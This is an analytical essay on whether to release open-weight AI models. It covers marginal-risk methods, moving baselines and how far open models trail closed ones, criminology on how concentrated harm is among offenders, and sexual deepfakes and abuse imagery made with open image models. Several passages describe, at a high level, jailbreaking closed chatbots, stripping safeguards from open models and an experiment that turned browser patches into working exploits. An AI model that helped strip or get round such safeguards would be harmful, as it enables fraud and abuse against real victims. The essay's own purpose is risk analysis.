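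The argument also does not require restricting most open models. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, noted that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others, and argued that treating them all alike makes little sense. They wanted openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues would allow full release if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards, staged or restricted release if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and no release if the risk is higher. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

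It is hard to demonstrate that a model is safe. Özcan and colleagues warned that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. It is surely some evidence about the models already released, but not much about a future model with new capabilities. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company had made the model available to the public but kept its weights private.

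A rule that demanded proof of safety would therefore stop some closed models as well as open ones. Critics of open release who don't want to stop those closed models have to accept some probability of disaster. They then need to explain why the risk is worth taking, and much of the answer will be what well-meaning users can do with the model.

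## The case for counting only the harm that release adds

Some researchers think that counting good and bad users cannot settle whether to release a model. Malicious people already have search engines, older models and advice from other criminals, so these researchers count only the harm that would not have happened without the release. One attacker who gains a lot from the model may therefore add far more risk than a thousand fraudsters who gain nothing new from it.

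*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for assessing marginal risk. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. The group thought that much of the earlier research had not compared the risks of open models with those of existing technology. For instance, an open model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet.

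### Six steps, applied to phishing

The method has six steps. Spear phishing is a good example because it is an old crime that consists largely of writing. The fraudster sends a message tailored to one person, often posing as a colleague or a bank.

An analyst first identifies the threat by specifying who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. Kapoor and colleagues thought a 2023 paper by Hazell did this well. The attackers it described had little skill, planned the fraud themselves and used a language model to write the emails.

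The next step is to estimate the existing risk, meaning how much harm this kind of fraud does without open models. Hazell described some successful scams but not their total harm to society. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is more systematic. It covers several types of cybercrime, including phishing by the least capable attackers it considers, and estimates the risk if attackers got little benefit from AI, then the risk if they used it fully. The difference is what AI in general adds, so an analyst would still have to work out how much of it comes from open models.

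The next step is to assess the existing defences, which in this case are mainly the filters in email services and operating systems. Kapoor and colleagues criticised Hazell for not examining how well these defences work.

Once analysts have established the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, they can look for evidence of marginal risk. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 scam emails a month and five people lose money. If an open model writes the emails, eight people do, so the model adds three victims a month. But if the gang could have reached seven by jailbreaking a closed chatbot, publishing the weights added only one. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to compare open models with closed ones as well, because closed models' safeguards also fail.

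The analyst must also ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Email providers might train better filters, perhaps using open models. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Here the analyst might be assuming that filters will keep working and that the gang used to pay a lot for writing. If it paid little, a free model won't help it much.

For phishing, this suggests a modest gain for each gang, though studies of what criminals do would be better evidence than an invented gang. The number of malicious users still matters, because one extra victim a month per gang adds up to a large harm if there are ten thousand gangs. The method also leaves out the benefits of release and any risk nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues themselves said it was not a complete way to decide whether to publish a model.

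### What the evidence supported in 2024, and what has changed

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded only that these studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the risks were small. They provisionally judged that open models added considerable risk when people used them to make sexual images of real people without consent, but little when people used them to search software for flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated that search with open models, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools.

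The US government reached a similarly cautious position that July. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden had ordered, drew on 332 public comments. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones, and be ready to act. It thought that in the near term, open weights might help cyber attackers most with phishing and similar tricks. It also saw a problem with waiting for evidence, since proof that a model is dangerous might arrive only after its release.

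Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assessment of software flaws, which they illustrated with Llama 2 spotting a flaw in a short piece of code, is now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the organization's researchers used the open model GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser in October 2026. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers, not criminals, ran this experiment, but it makes it hard to argue that open models add little to what an attacker can do.

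It is less clear whether this has led to much more harm. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had become as capable as Claude Mythos, a closed model that Anthropic had presented in April as a serious security concern. More than a month after Z.AI published the weights, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed. A run of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. A month with little visible harm was not strong evidence that the release was safe, because criminals need time to turn a flaw into a theft and victims may not notice at once.

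Research practice has changed less than the models have. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. The US government has not restricted open weights either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it.

### The moving baseline

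Any estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline to compare the release with. The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond the risks from closed models, other technology and weights already in circulation. The comparison with existing weights makes sense for someone deciding about a single model, because withholding a model that is no better than one people can already download prevents very little. In the phishing example, if an older open model already brings the gang eight victims a month, a new one that also brings eight adds none. The release may therefore account for three, one or none of the gang's eight victims, depending on the baseline.

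*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. With the second baseline, each model can look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the harm people can do with existing tools. Fifteen successive releases that each add 5% would all pass, but together they would more than double the harm. If the limit were measured from before the first release, the second would already exceed it. The additions can also come quickly. One participant in *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that ten companies each adding 1% in a month together add about 10%.

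*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope". It rejects comparing a new model with every other available model, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards, and suggests comparing it with standard tools such as internet searches instead. The NTIA used existing model weights as a baseline, but it also denied that the presence of unsafe systems makes it wise to distribute another.

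An open release can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of thirteen AI organisations and found that at least six considered risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, allowed it to adjust the security around a model if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remained more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues doubted that a regulator would let an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

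They also explained that a second model of equal ability may still add harm, because some risks grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, and because an attacker can combine two models with slightly different strengths. A weaker model may also add harm if it is much cheaper to run. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in simulated cyberattacks, a long run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which got less far. A criminal might accept the weaker model because it allows about seventy attempts for the price of one.

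### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed developer's safeguards do little to keep a capability from malicious users once those users can download an open model that does the same job. If open models are six months behind closed ones, the safeguards on a new closed model keep its capabilities from those users for about six months.

Current estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to seven. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

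The gap appears to be wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open model was six to seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5, which dates from April, and 171 for the best closed models. Claude Mythos scored 165, so Lambert slightly overstated GLM-5.3's performance when he treated the two as equals. Mantell and Stewart cautioned that some scores rested on only a few tests.

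AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests, and the choice of test can change the result a lot. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the public tests may make open models look more capable than they are.

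AISI described the gap as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, who can find and repair flaws before everyone else gets a similar tool without safeguards. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, by June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

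Defenders of release can argue that withholding one model achieves little if another developer would publish an equally good one two months later, because the release only brings the harm forward by two months. That may be right for any single model, but the gap between releases is short partly because many developers keep publishing. If each developer justifies its release by pointing to the next one, together they cause the spread that each treats as inevitable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns that AI companies might each behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

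### Whether anyone can agree on a baseline

Critics of marginal risk object that a comparison is not much use if everyone chooses a different baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers use a variety of baselines, some based on human performance. A developer that wants to compare its model with a competitor's may also be unable to do so. Williams and colleagues noted that companies struggle to assess their own models and often keep their safeguards confidential. This is less of a problem when the competitor's model is open, because anyone can test it.

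The usual reply is that absolute risk is even harder to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little data to calculate their probability. Williams and colleagues criticised comparisons with competitors but still considered marginal risk a sensible approach in general, because a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute figures. Kapoor and colleagues might add that without a comparison, regulators could restrict an open model for something any search engine can do.

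Researchers can also build a baseline from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates what the risk would be without language models, using the frequency of similar past events, case studies, incident reports and the judgement of specialists. This should work reasonably well for phishing, which happens every day, but it will work much less well for an attack that has happened once or never, because specialists then have little to rely on but their own judgement.

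Fixing the baseline at a particular date would stop it from moving, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others carried on with weaker safeguards. It also observed that a changing baseline allows "risk creep", and it regarded the choice as unresolved. A developer could report both the risk a model adds to that of today's models, which is what withholding it would prevent, and the risk that all releases together have added since a fixed date. If that total is already too high, withholding one more model of the same ability will not bring it down, and governments and companies will have to reduce the risk some other way.

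## What a small share of offenders says about total harm

An estimate of marginal risk compares the total harm people would do with a model and without it. The malicious share of users isn't enough to determine either total. To infer that a model will do little harm because few of its users are malicious, one must assume how many people that is and how much harm each of them does. Nobody has measured this for open-weight models, but criminologists have measured it for ordinary crime for more than fifty years.

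### What goes into the total

Suppose that malicious user *i* makes *a*ᵢ attempts to cause some kind of harm in a year, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, and that each success does harm *h*ᵢ. The expected total is the sum of these products over all malicious users:

Total harm = Σ (*a*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ)

A fraudster who sends 1,000 messages a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking $500 from somebody, adds $500 to the total.

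*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates cybercrime risk by combining the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when criminals used the AI systems of the time than when they did not. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, so AI seemed to add to both the number of attacks and their effect. The researchers called these results tentative and advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

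*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also accounts for how a developer releases a model. For each route to harm, its equation multiplies the usual volume of opportunities, the extra volume of attacks that AI makes possible, the chance of success and the harm per successful attack. It then weights the result by how exposed that route is under a given form of release, and adds up the routes. Neither approach has a separate term for the share of users who mean well.

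Well-meaning users can still affect total harm, but only by changing the number of malicious users, how many attempts they make, how likely each attempt is to succeed, or how much damage a successful one does. Someone who talks a friend out of committing fraud leaves one fewer malicious user, and someone who reports a fraudster's account may reduce the number of attempts. A programmer who fixes a flaw makes attacks on it less likely to succeed, and a company with good backups loses less when an attack does succeed. A person who uses the model to write a novel changes none of these things. Well-meaning users can also increase total harm. For example, a hobbyist might remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for other novelists, and a fraudster could then use it without having to remove the safeguards himself.

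In the following example, the malicious share of users and total harm move in opposite directions. All the malicious users are like the fraudster above, so each does the same amount of harm.

| Situation | Users | Malicious users | Malicious share | Chance of success per message | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 |
| More users | 3 million | 150 | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 | $75,000 |
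| More users and a better filter | 3 million | 150 | 0.005% | 1 in 2,000 | $37,500 |

When the model becomes more popular, the malicious share halves but harm rises by half. The mere presence of nearly two million extra well-meaning users does nothing to prevent this. Some of them could offset the fifty extra fraudsters by building a better spam filter, but it would have to cut the fraudsters' chance of success by a third to bring harm back to $50,000. Defenders of release can fairly reply that a larger user base may be more likely to include people who build filters, though the malicious share is not evidence of this.

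The malicious share is more useful for estimating how many people a restriction would inconvenience for each malicious user it stopped. That number is 9,999 for the early release and 19,999 after the model becomes popular. The inconvenience is a real drawback of restriction, but the number doesn't measure how much the fraudsters steal.

### A few boys in Philadelphia

The example's least realistic assumption is that all offenders do equal harm. The best-known evidence against it comes from the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang and his colleagues. They used school, police and court records to follow 9,945 boys who were born in 1945 and lived in Philadelphia from their tenth to their eighteenth birthday. About 35% of the boys had at least one recorded police contact for an offence, whether or not it led to an arrest.

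According to the summary in *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort II* (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1984), 627 boys had five or more police contacts, and the researchers called them "chronic offenders". They were 6% of all the boys and 18% of the offenders, but accounted for 52% of the offences. That is an average of more than eight offences each, compared with fewer than two for the other offenders. Their share of serious crime was even larger, including 71% of the homicides and 82% of the robberies.

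Most boys with a police record were not chronic offenders. *Prevalence of Delinquency* (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1990) reports that 16.2% of the boys had one recorded offence and 12.4% had two to four. The one-time offenders were the largest group of offenders but accounted for only about a sixth of the offences. Boys with two to four offences accounted for about a third.

Tracy and colleagues then repeated the study with 13,160 boys born in Philadelphia in 1958. Chronic offenders made up 7.5% of these boys and accounted for 61% of their offences, so the original result was not limited to one generation.

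Comparing the two generations shows that the share of boys who offend can be a misleading guide to the harm they do. The share with any police contact fell slightly, from 35% to 33%. But the boys born in 1958 committed 1,159 offences per thousand boys, against 1,027 for those born in 1945, and their rate of serious violent offences was more than three times as high. Tracy and colleagues thought official police and court policy had been much the same for both generations, so the difference was probably real, though they could not rule out a change in how officers dealt with boys informally.

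### The most active tenth

Offender concentration is the share of all crime that the most active offenders commit. In the Philadelphia figures, the same 627 boys make up 6% of all the boys studied and 18% of those who had offended. People who quote such figures do not always make clear which group the percentage is based on.

*Compared to what?* (Eck, Lee and colleagues, 2017) brought together three systematic reviews of how unevenly crime falls among offenders, victims and places. The review of offenders found 73 studies and used the 30 that gave at least two points on the curve between 0 and 100%. Each point paired a percentage of people with the percentage of crime they had committed, such as the 6% and 52% from Philadelphia. The reviewers sorted the points into a hundred groups by the percentage of people, took the median percentage of crime in each group, and fitted a logarithmic curve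 to the medians. They did this separately for studies of whole populations and studies of offenders only.

The most active 10% of people accounted for about 66% of crime, and the most active 20% for about 80%. Crime was less concentrated among offenders, where the most active 10% accounted for about 41% and the most active 20% for about 58%.

The two sets of figures differ because most people in a population commit no recorded crime. About 35% of the boys in the first Philadelphia study had offended, so the most active tenth of all the boys would have been nearly 29% of the offenders. That larger group committed more crime than the most active tenth of the offenders did.

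A population figure therefore depends on how many harmless people the researchers include. Eck and colleagues found the same effect when they mapped crime in Cincinnati. Crime looked much more concentrated among addresses than among neighbourhoods, largely because about 83% of addresses had no crime while every neighbourhood had some. Likewise, if a million novelists downloaded an open-weight model, harm would look more concentrated among its users without making anyone safer.

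The figure for offenders only is the better guide to what happens when more malicious users arrive. Suppose the hundred fraudsters in the early release follow the pattern in the review, so that ten of them do 41% of the harm, each about six times as much as each of the other ninety. If the fifty who join later are all like the ninety, total harm rises by about a third, and if they are all like the ten, it roughly triples, though the malicious share of users is 0.005% in both cases.

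These curves come mostly from studies of young American men, and the reviewers considered only work in English. The population curve also relies on official records, which miss unreported and unsolved crimes and so could make crime look less concentrated than it is. A crude comparison with a RAND Corporation survey of prisoners suggests roughly four times as much concentration at the high end as Wolfgang found. But records could also exaggerate concentration if the police watch known offenders more closely than everyone else.

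Concentration is also common outside crime. Eck and colleagues listed many other examples, including wealth, earthquakes, visits to websites and an Irish deer herd in which 3% of the males had 73% of the successful matings. They recommended assuming that anything of this kind is concentrated until data show otherwise. That assumption is probably sensible for the misuse of AI models too, but it can't be used to estimate the total amount of misuse, since crime can be just as concentrated in a town with ten crimes a year as in one with ten thousand.

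### Why occasional offenders still matter

Occasional offenders also contribute substantially to ordinary crime, so critics of open release would go too far if they took the Philadelphia results to mean that only a handful of dedicated criminals matter. If the most active tenth of offenders commit 41% of crimes, the other nine tenths commit 59%. A tool that made all the occasional offenders twice as active would therefore add more crime than one that did the same for the most active tenth.

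This could happen with language models, which may help a clumsy beginner more than an expert. The evidence so far is mixed. In the nine scenarios of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, neither the least nor the most capable attackers consistently gained more from AI.

A much larger study also shows how much occasional offenders contribute to violent crime. In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used national registers to follow about 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They counted convictions from 1973 to 2004 for violent crimes such as homicide, assault, robbery and arson, but left out sexual offences.

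| Violent convictions per person | Share of the population | Share of people with a violent conviction | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2.9% | 74% | 37% |
| 3 to 10 | 0.9% | 23% | 43% |
| 11 or more | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |

The 1% in the study's title are the people with three or more convictions. A country can evidently have a lot of violence even though 99% of its people are not persistently violent.

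The people with one or two convictions accounted for about 40% of convictions for aggravated violence, which includes murder. That was slightly more than their share of all violent convictions, so their crimes were not milder on the whole. Falk and colleagues pointed out that some of them may have had so few convictions because long prison sentences left them less opportunity to reoffend.

Falk and colleagues identified the 1% by looking back over three decades. One early warning sign was a young age at first violent conviction. Of the people with 11 or more violent convictions, 60% got their first between the ages of 15 and 18, against 27% of those with one or two. But police relying on that sign alone would have been wrong more often than not, since nearly two thirds of everyone first convicted at that age had no more than two violent convictions by the end of 2004. Of the people with one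 violent conviction, 44% got a second, while 59% of those with two got a third and 68% of those with three got a fourth.

Stopping every violent career after the third conviction could have prevented about a third of all violent convictions. The researchers wrote that it would have prevented more than half, but this seems to be a mistake. Their figure of 53% counts all the convictions of people who reached a fourth, including the first three, which the policy would have come too late to prevent. The 24,342 people with at least three convictions had 148,168 between them. Subtracting three for each person leaves about 75,000 that the policy could have prevented, or 32% of the total. That would still be a large reduction, but about half of this group's convictions would have happened anyway.

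If a few accounts do most of the harm, the operator of a closed model can prevent much of it by finding and banning them, but a developer who has published a model's weights has no accounts to ban. Such concentration is therefore a better reason for optimism about closed models than about open ones.

### Counting harm instead of crimes

Most of these studies count a shoplifting and a stabbing as one crime each, or at best separate violent crimes from the rest. In the harm formula, they measure the number of successful attempts but not *h*, the harm each one does. *The adoption of a crime harm index* (van Ruitenburg and Ruiter, 2022), which reviews attempts to solve this problem, notes that a fall in petty theft can hide a rise in robbery.

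A crime harm index gives each type of offence a weight, usually based on the punishment for it. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index uses the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines suggest as a starting point for a first offence. Canada's index multiplies the proportion of offenders who go to prison for a crime by the average length of their sentences. These weights are only a rough guide to harm, partly because a sentence also reflects how much the offender is to blame, but they are surely better than treating all crimes as equal. In police data on criminals who recruited accomplices, two people had the same number of crimes, but one person's crimes scored 97 times as high on the Cambridge index as the other's.

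Liggins (2019), in *Targeting the Most Harmful Offenders for an English Police Agency*, applied the Cambridge index to 39,545 people whom Northamptonshire Police had linked to solved crimes between 2010 and 2016. Half of the harm came from 2.7% of these offenders, while half of the crimes came from 21.2%. 7.6% of the offenders accounted for 80% of the harm, compared with 54.2% for 80% of the crimes.

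The most harmful offenders were often not the most prolific, so police who watched only the people with the longest records would have missed many of them. About a third of the group responsible for 80% of the harm had only one recorded offence. Crimes also tended to become less serious as an offender's record grew, from an average of 74 days on the index for a first offence to 36 for a twelfth.

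The list of most harmful offenders also changed quickly. In 2010, 610 people accounted for 80% of the harm. Only 3.4% of them were in the equivalent group in 2011, and more than three quarters had no further detected offence that year. Liggins did not have prison records, so it is unclear how many had stopped offending and how many were in prison. In either case, the 2010 list would have been of little use for predicting who would be on the 2011 list.

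The police had also failed to identify an offender for many crimes. The people who accounted for 80% of the harm from solved crimes accounted for only 32% of the harm from all recorded crimes. Nobody knows whether the same few people or a much larger group committed the unsolved crimes.

The pattern in Northamptonshire probably understates how uneven harm can be. A county police force mostly records crimes with one or a few victims, whereas a small number of terrorist attacks and wars cause much of the death toll from such events. An average taken from ordinary crime would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of attacks and wars.

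### Offenders online

Online crime resembles AI misuse more closely than street crime does, and some of it is even more concentrated among a few offenders. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR reported on a study of hackers who deface websites by replacing their pages. From January 2010 to March 2017, 66,553 hackers claimed 2.7 million defacements on Zone-H, a site where they publicise their work. The most persistently active group made up 2.9% of the hackers and was responsible for 68.5% of the defacements. Hackers in this group averaged roughly 960 defacements each, compared with about 13 for the rest.

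These figures rely on hackers' own reports, so they leave out anyone who chose not to publicize their attacks. NSCR explained that a hacker's name on the site can belong to a group, so some of the most active "offenders" may be several people. The study counted a defaced hospital website the same as a defaced fan page.

Clayton, Moore and Christin collected similar findings for crimes committed for money in *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration*. On Silk Road, an anonymous online market, the top 3% of sellers handled more than half of the transactions by volume. In one network that paid people to spread fake antivirus software, four of the 140 members made more than $500,000 each, while 96 made nothing. In a larger network, just over half of the 1,107 members made nothing. In a scam common in Japan, a website tells visitors that they have agreed to pay a registration fee. Eight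 groups were behind half of the cases that researchers found between 2006 and 2009.

Clayton and colleagues thought that the main reason was economic. Most of the cost of an online crime comes at the start, when someone has to write the malicious software and find a way to spread it. After that, attacking each additional victim costs very little. A burglar has to break into each house separately, but a successful online criminal can make a huge number of attempts. Experience also matters, since a newcomer to spamming has to learn to evade filters that other spammers have dealt with for years.

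Language models could make harm either less or more concentrated among offenders, and total harm would go up in both cases. If a model supplies the skill that beginners lack, more of the people who now earn nothing might start to succeed, which would spread the harm across more offenders. But the people who already run large operations could use the same model to expand them, which would increase their share of the harm.

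Some apparent concentration comes from the way researchers collect their data. Clayton and colleagues gave the example of PhishTank, a public list of phishing websites that many academics have used. It contained only about 40% of all phishing addresses but every one that imitated PayPal, so studies based on it overstated PayPal's dominance as a target. Studying the misuse of open models through media reports could lead to a similar mistake, because journalists are more likely to hear about a spectacular case than about many small frauds.

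The harm formula also leaves out people who supply tools to other offenders. Clayton and colleagues described Gold Coders, a software company whose code ran three quarters of the investment scams in one study. The formula assigns the stolen money to the people who operated those scams, but many of them might never have started without the software. The production of models for sexual deepfakes is similarly concentrated among a few makers. When a hobbyist publishes a model without its safeguards, the formula assigns the resulting harm only to the people who use the model to cause it.

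### Members who never attack

Even when a service is meant for criminals, most of its members can do no harm. *More Amazon than Mafia* (Musotto and Wall, 2020) studied StressSquadZ, a pseudonym for a website that sold attacks designed to knock other websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Such services can legally be used to test a website with its owner's consent, but customers used this one mainly without consent. Only 127 of its 1,451 members, or 9%, appear to have carried out an attack.

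The payments were uneven too. About half were for a $1.99 trial and brought in only about a tenth of the income. Customers whom Musotto and Wall classed as professionals made 6% of the payments and provided about two fifths of the income. However, spending is an imperfect measure of harm, and the researchers could not match the payment records to the forum members who had launched attacks. They also had to assume that each account belonged to a different person.

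These results show how hard it is to say who counts as a malicious user. Many members seem to have joined out of curiosity, and some may have meant to attack someone and lost interest. Counting every member as malicious would exaggerate the number of attackers more than tenfold. But while a survey could have accurately described StressSquadZ users as mostly harmless, the 91% who apparently never attacked anyone did not reduce the harm done by the 127 who did.

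Removing the worst offenders may not help for long if others take their place. In April 2018, when the authorities closed Webstresser, a large service of the same kind, attacks fell by 60%, but Musotto and Wall noted that new services soon filled the gap. After police shut down Silk Road, several imitators appeared, and Clayton and colleagues judged that the market as a whole became more robust. In such cases, more people are willing to offend than are active at any one time.

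Clayton and colleagues therefore advised researchers to predict how criminals will respond before recommending ways to disrupt them. The best targets are things that criminals cannot easily replace. In a study of goods advertised through spam, three banks handled 95% of the payments, and a seller who loses a bank may struggle to find another. But a fraudster who loses one copy of an open-weight model can download it again elsewhere.

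## Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery from open image models

A supplier can do even more harm when the product is a file that anyone can copy for free. People share altered versions of open image models this way, including some made to produce sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of identifiable people. These deepfakes are probably the best-documented harm from open-weight models of any kind. They are also a fair test of the majority argument, because the same models have many legitimate users in art, design, advertising and animation. Kapoor and colleagues found little proof of added risk in most areas, but they made an exception for this one.

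### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Stability AI published the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and Black Forest Labs released another, Flux, two years later. Many users fine-tune these models and upload the resulting variants for others to download. A variant might specialise in watercolours or in a particular person's face.

On Civitai, a popular site for sharing variants of image models, uploaders can add the tag "Celebrity" to variants that depict a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used public records to count every variant with this tag. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The subjects ranged from film stars to someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

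Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from the sites Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with very few downloads. From the names and descriptions, they judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, who was a woman in 96% of cases.

Some of these variants may have had innocent uses. The researchers chose not to generate any images, so they inferred each variant's purpose from its labels. Of the variants tagged "Celebrity", 14.5% were also tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai's rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide a variant's purpose. Parody and fan art would also be unlikely to focus so heavily on women. The figure of almost 35,000 probably overstates the number of models intended for sexual images,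 but it leaves out models that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

### One upload, many users

The 34,439 variants came from 2,804 accounts. Almost half of the accounts, 1,397, had uploaded just one variant each, and together they contributed only 4% of the total. The busiest account had uploaded 975, so banning it would have removed less than 3% of the collection. Most of the variants came from the 1,406 accounts in between, which averaged 23 each.

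The average variant had about 430 downloads, and the average uploader's variants had more than 5,000 in total. The hundred most popular variants, 0.3% of the total, accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads. Each downloaded copy can produce any number of images. Few people need to know how to fine-tune a model, because one person with that skill can supply thousands of others.

Other makers produce sexual images on request. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected posts for 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask for sexual images of someone and others make them. Automatic classifiers identified 24,105 such images and videos and 16,876 requests. Sixty-one named accounts posted 21% of the images and videos, and the most prolific posted 780. Because 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, nobody can tell how concentrated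 the rest of the production was.

These makers also seem to have increased demand. The five threads with the most requests were all started by one of the 61, and requests peaked when the most prolific maker opened new threads. Seventeen of the 61 gave others technical advice.

Cui and colleagues could match only 23% of the requests to a response. They probably missed some matches because they relied on face recognition, but there was evidently a lot of unmet demand. If image models become easier to use, people whose requests went unanswered may start making the images themselves, and abuse would then increase even if no one became more malicious.

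Three quarters of the requests and 56% of the finished items were of people who were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues compared the 56% with less than 5% in earlier research and concluded that abuse had shifted towards people the requesters knew. The comparison exaggerates the shift, because some of the earlier research covered a site that allowed only celebrities. But whatever the trend, 12,615 requests for people who were not celebrities is a large number for one board in six weeks.

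Detection software attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and two thirds of the videos to Wan, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such software makes mistakes, but the variants people shared on the board were of these same models.

### The abusive share

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled thousands of ordinary variants by hand, so their sample gives a rough idea of how much of each site's activity involved models of real people.

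| Site and base model | Variants examined | Variants of real people | Share of variants | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% | 21% |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% | 3.3% |

For the two base models together, variants that depict real people received 12% of the downloads on Civitai and about 1% on Hugging Face. These percentages don't measure the share of users who are malicious, because a download counts the same whether a fan uses it to make an innocent poster or a man uses it to make pornography of the same actress. The man may also make thousands of images from that one download.

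Still, the figures support the majority argument's premise. About seven in eight downloads in the Civitai sample were for something other than a real person's likeness, while the rest, almost 1.5 million, were for likenesses of real people.

The share also varied widely between sites and models, so open image models don't have one fixed malicious share. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content that depicted people without their consent, but its staff had missed nearly 200 of the variants in the sample. Civitai allowed models of real people as long as the pictures advertising them were not sexual. By December 2024, 44% of new Flux variants on Civitai depicted an identifiable person.

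### Imagery of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has the best figures on AI-generated images of children. In its report *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

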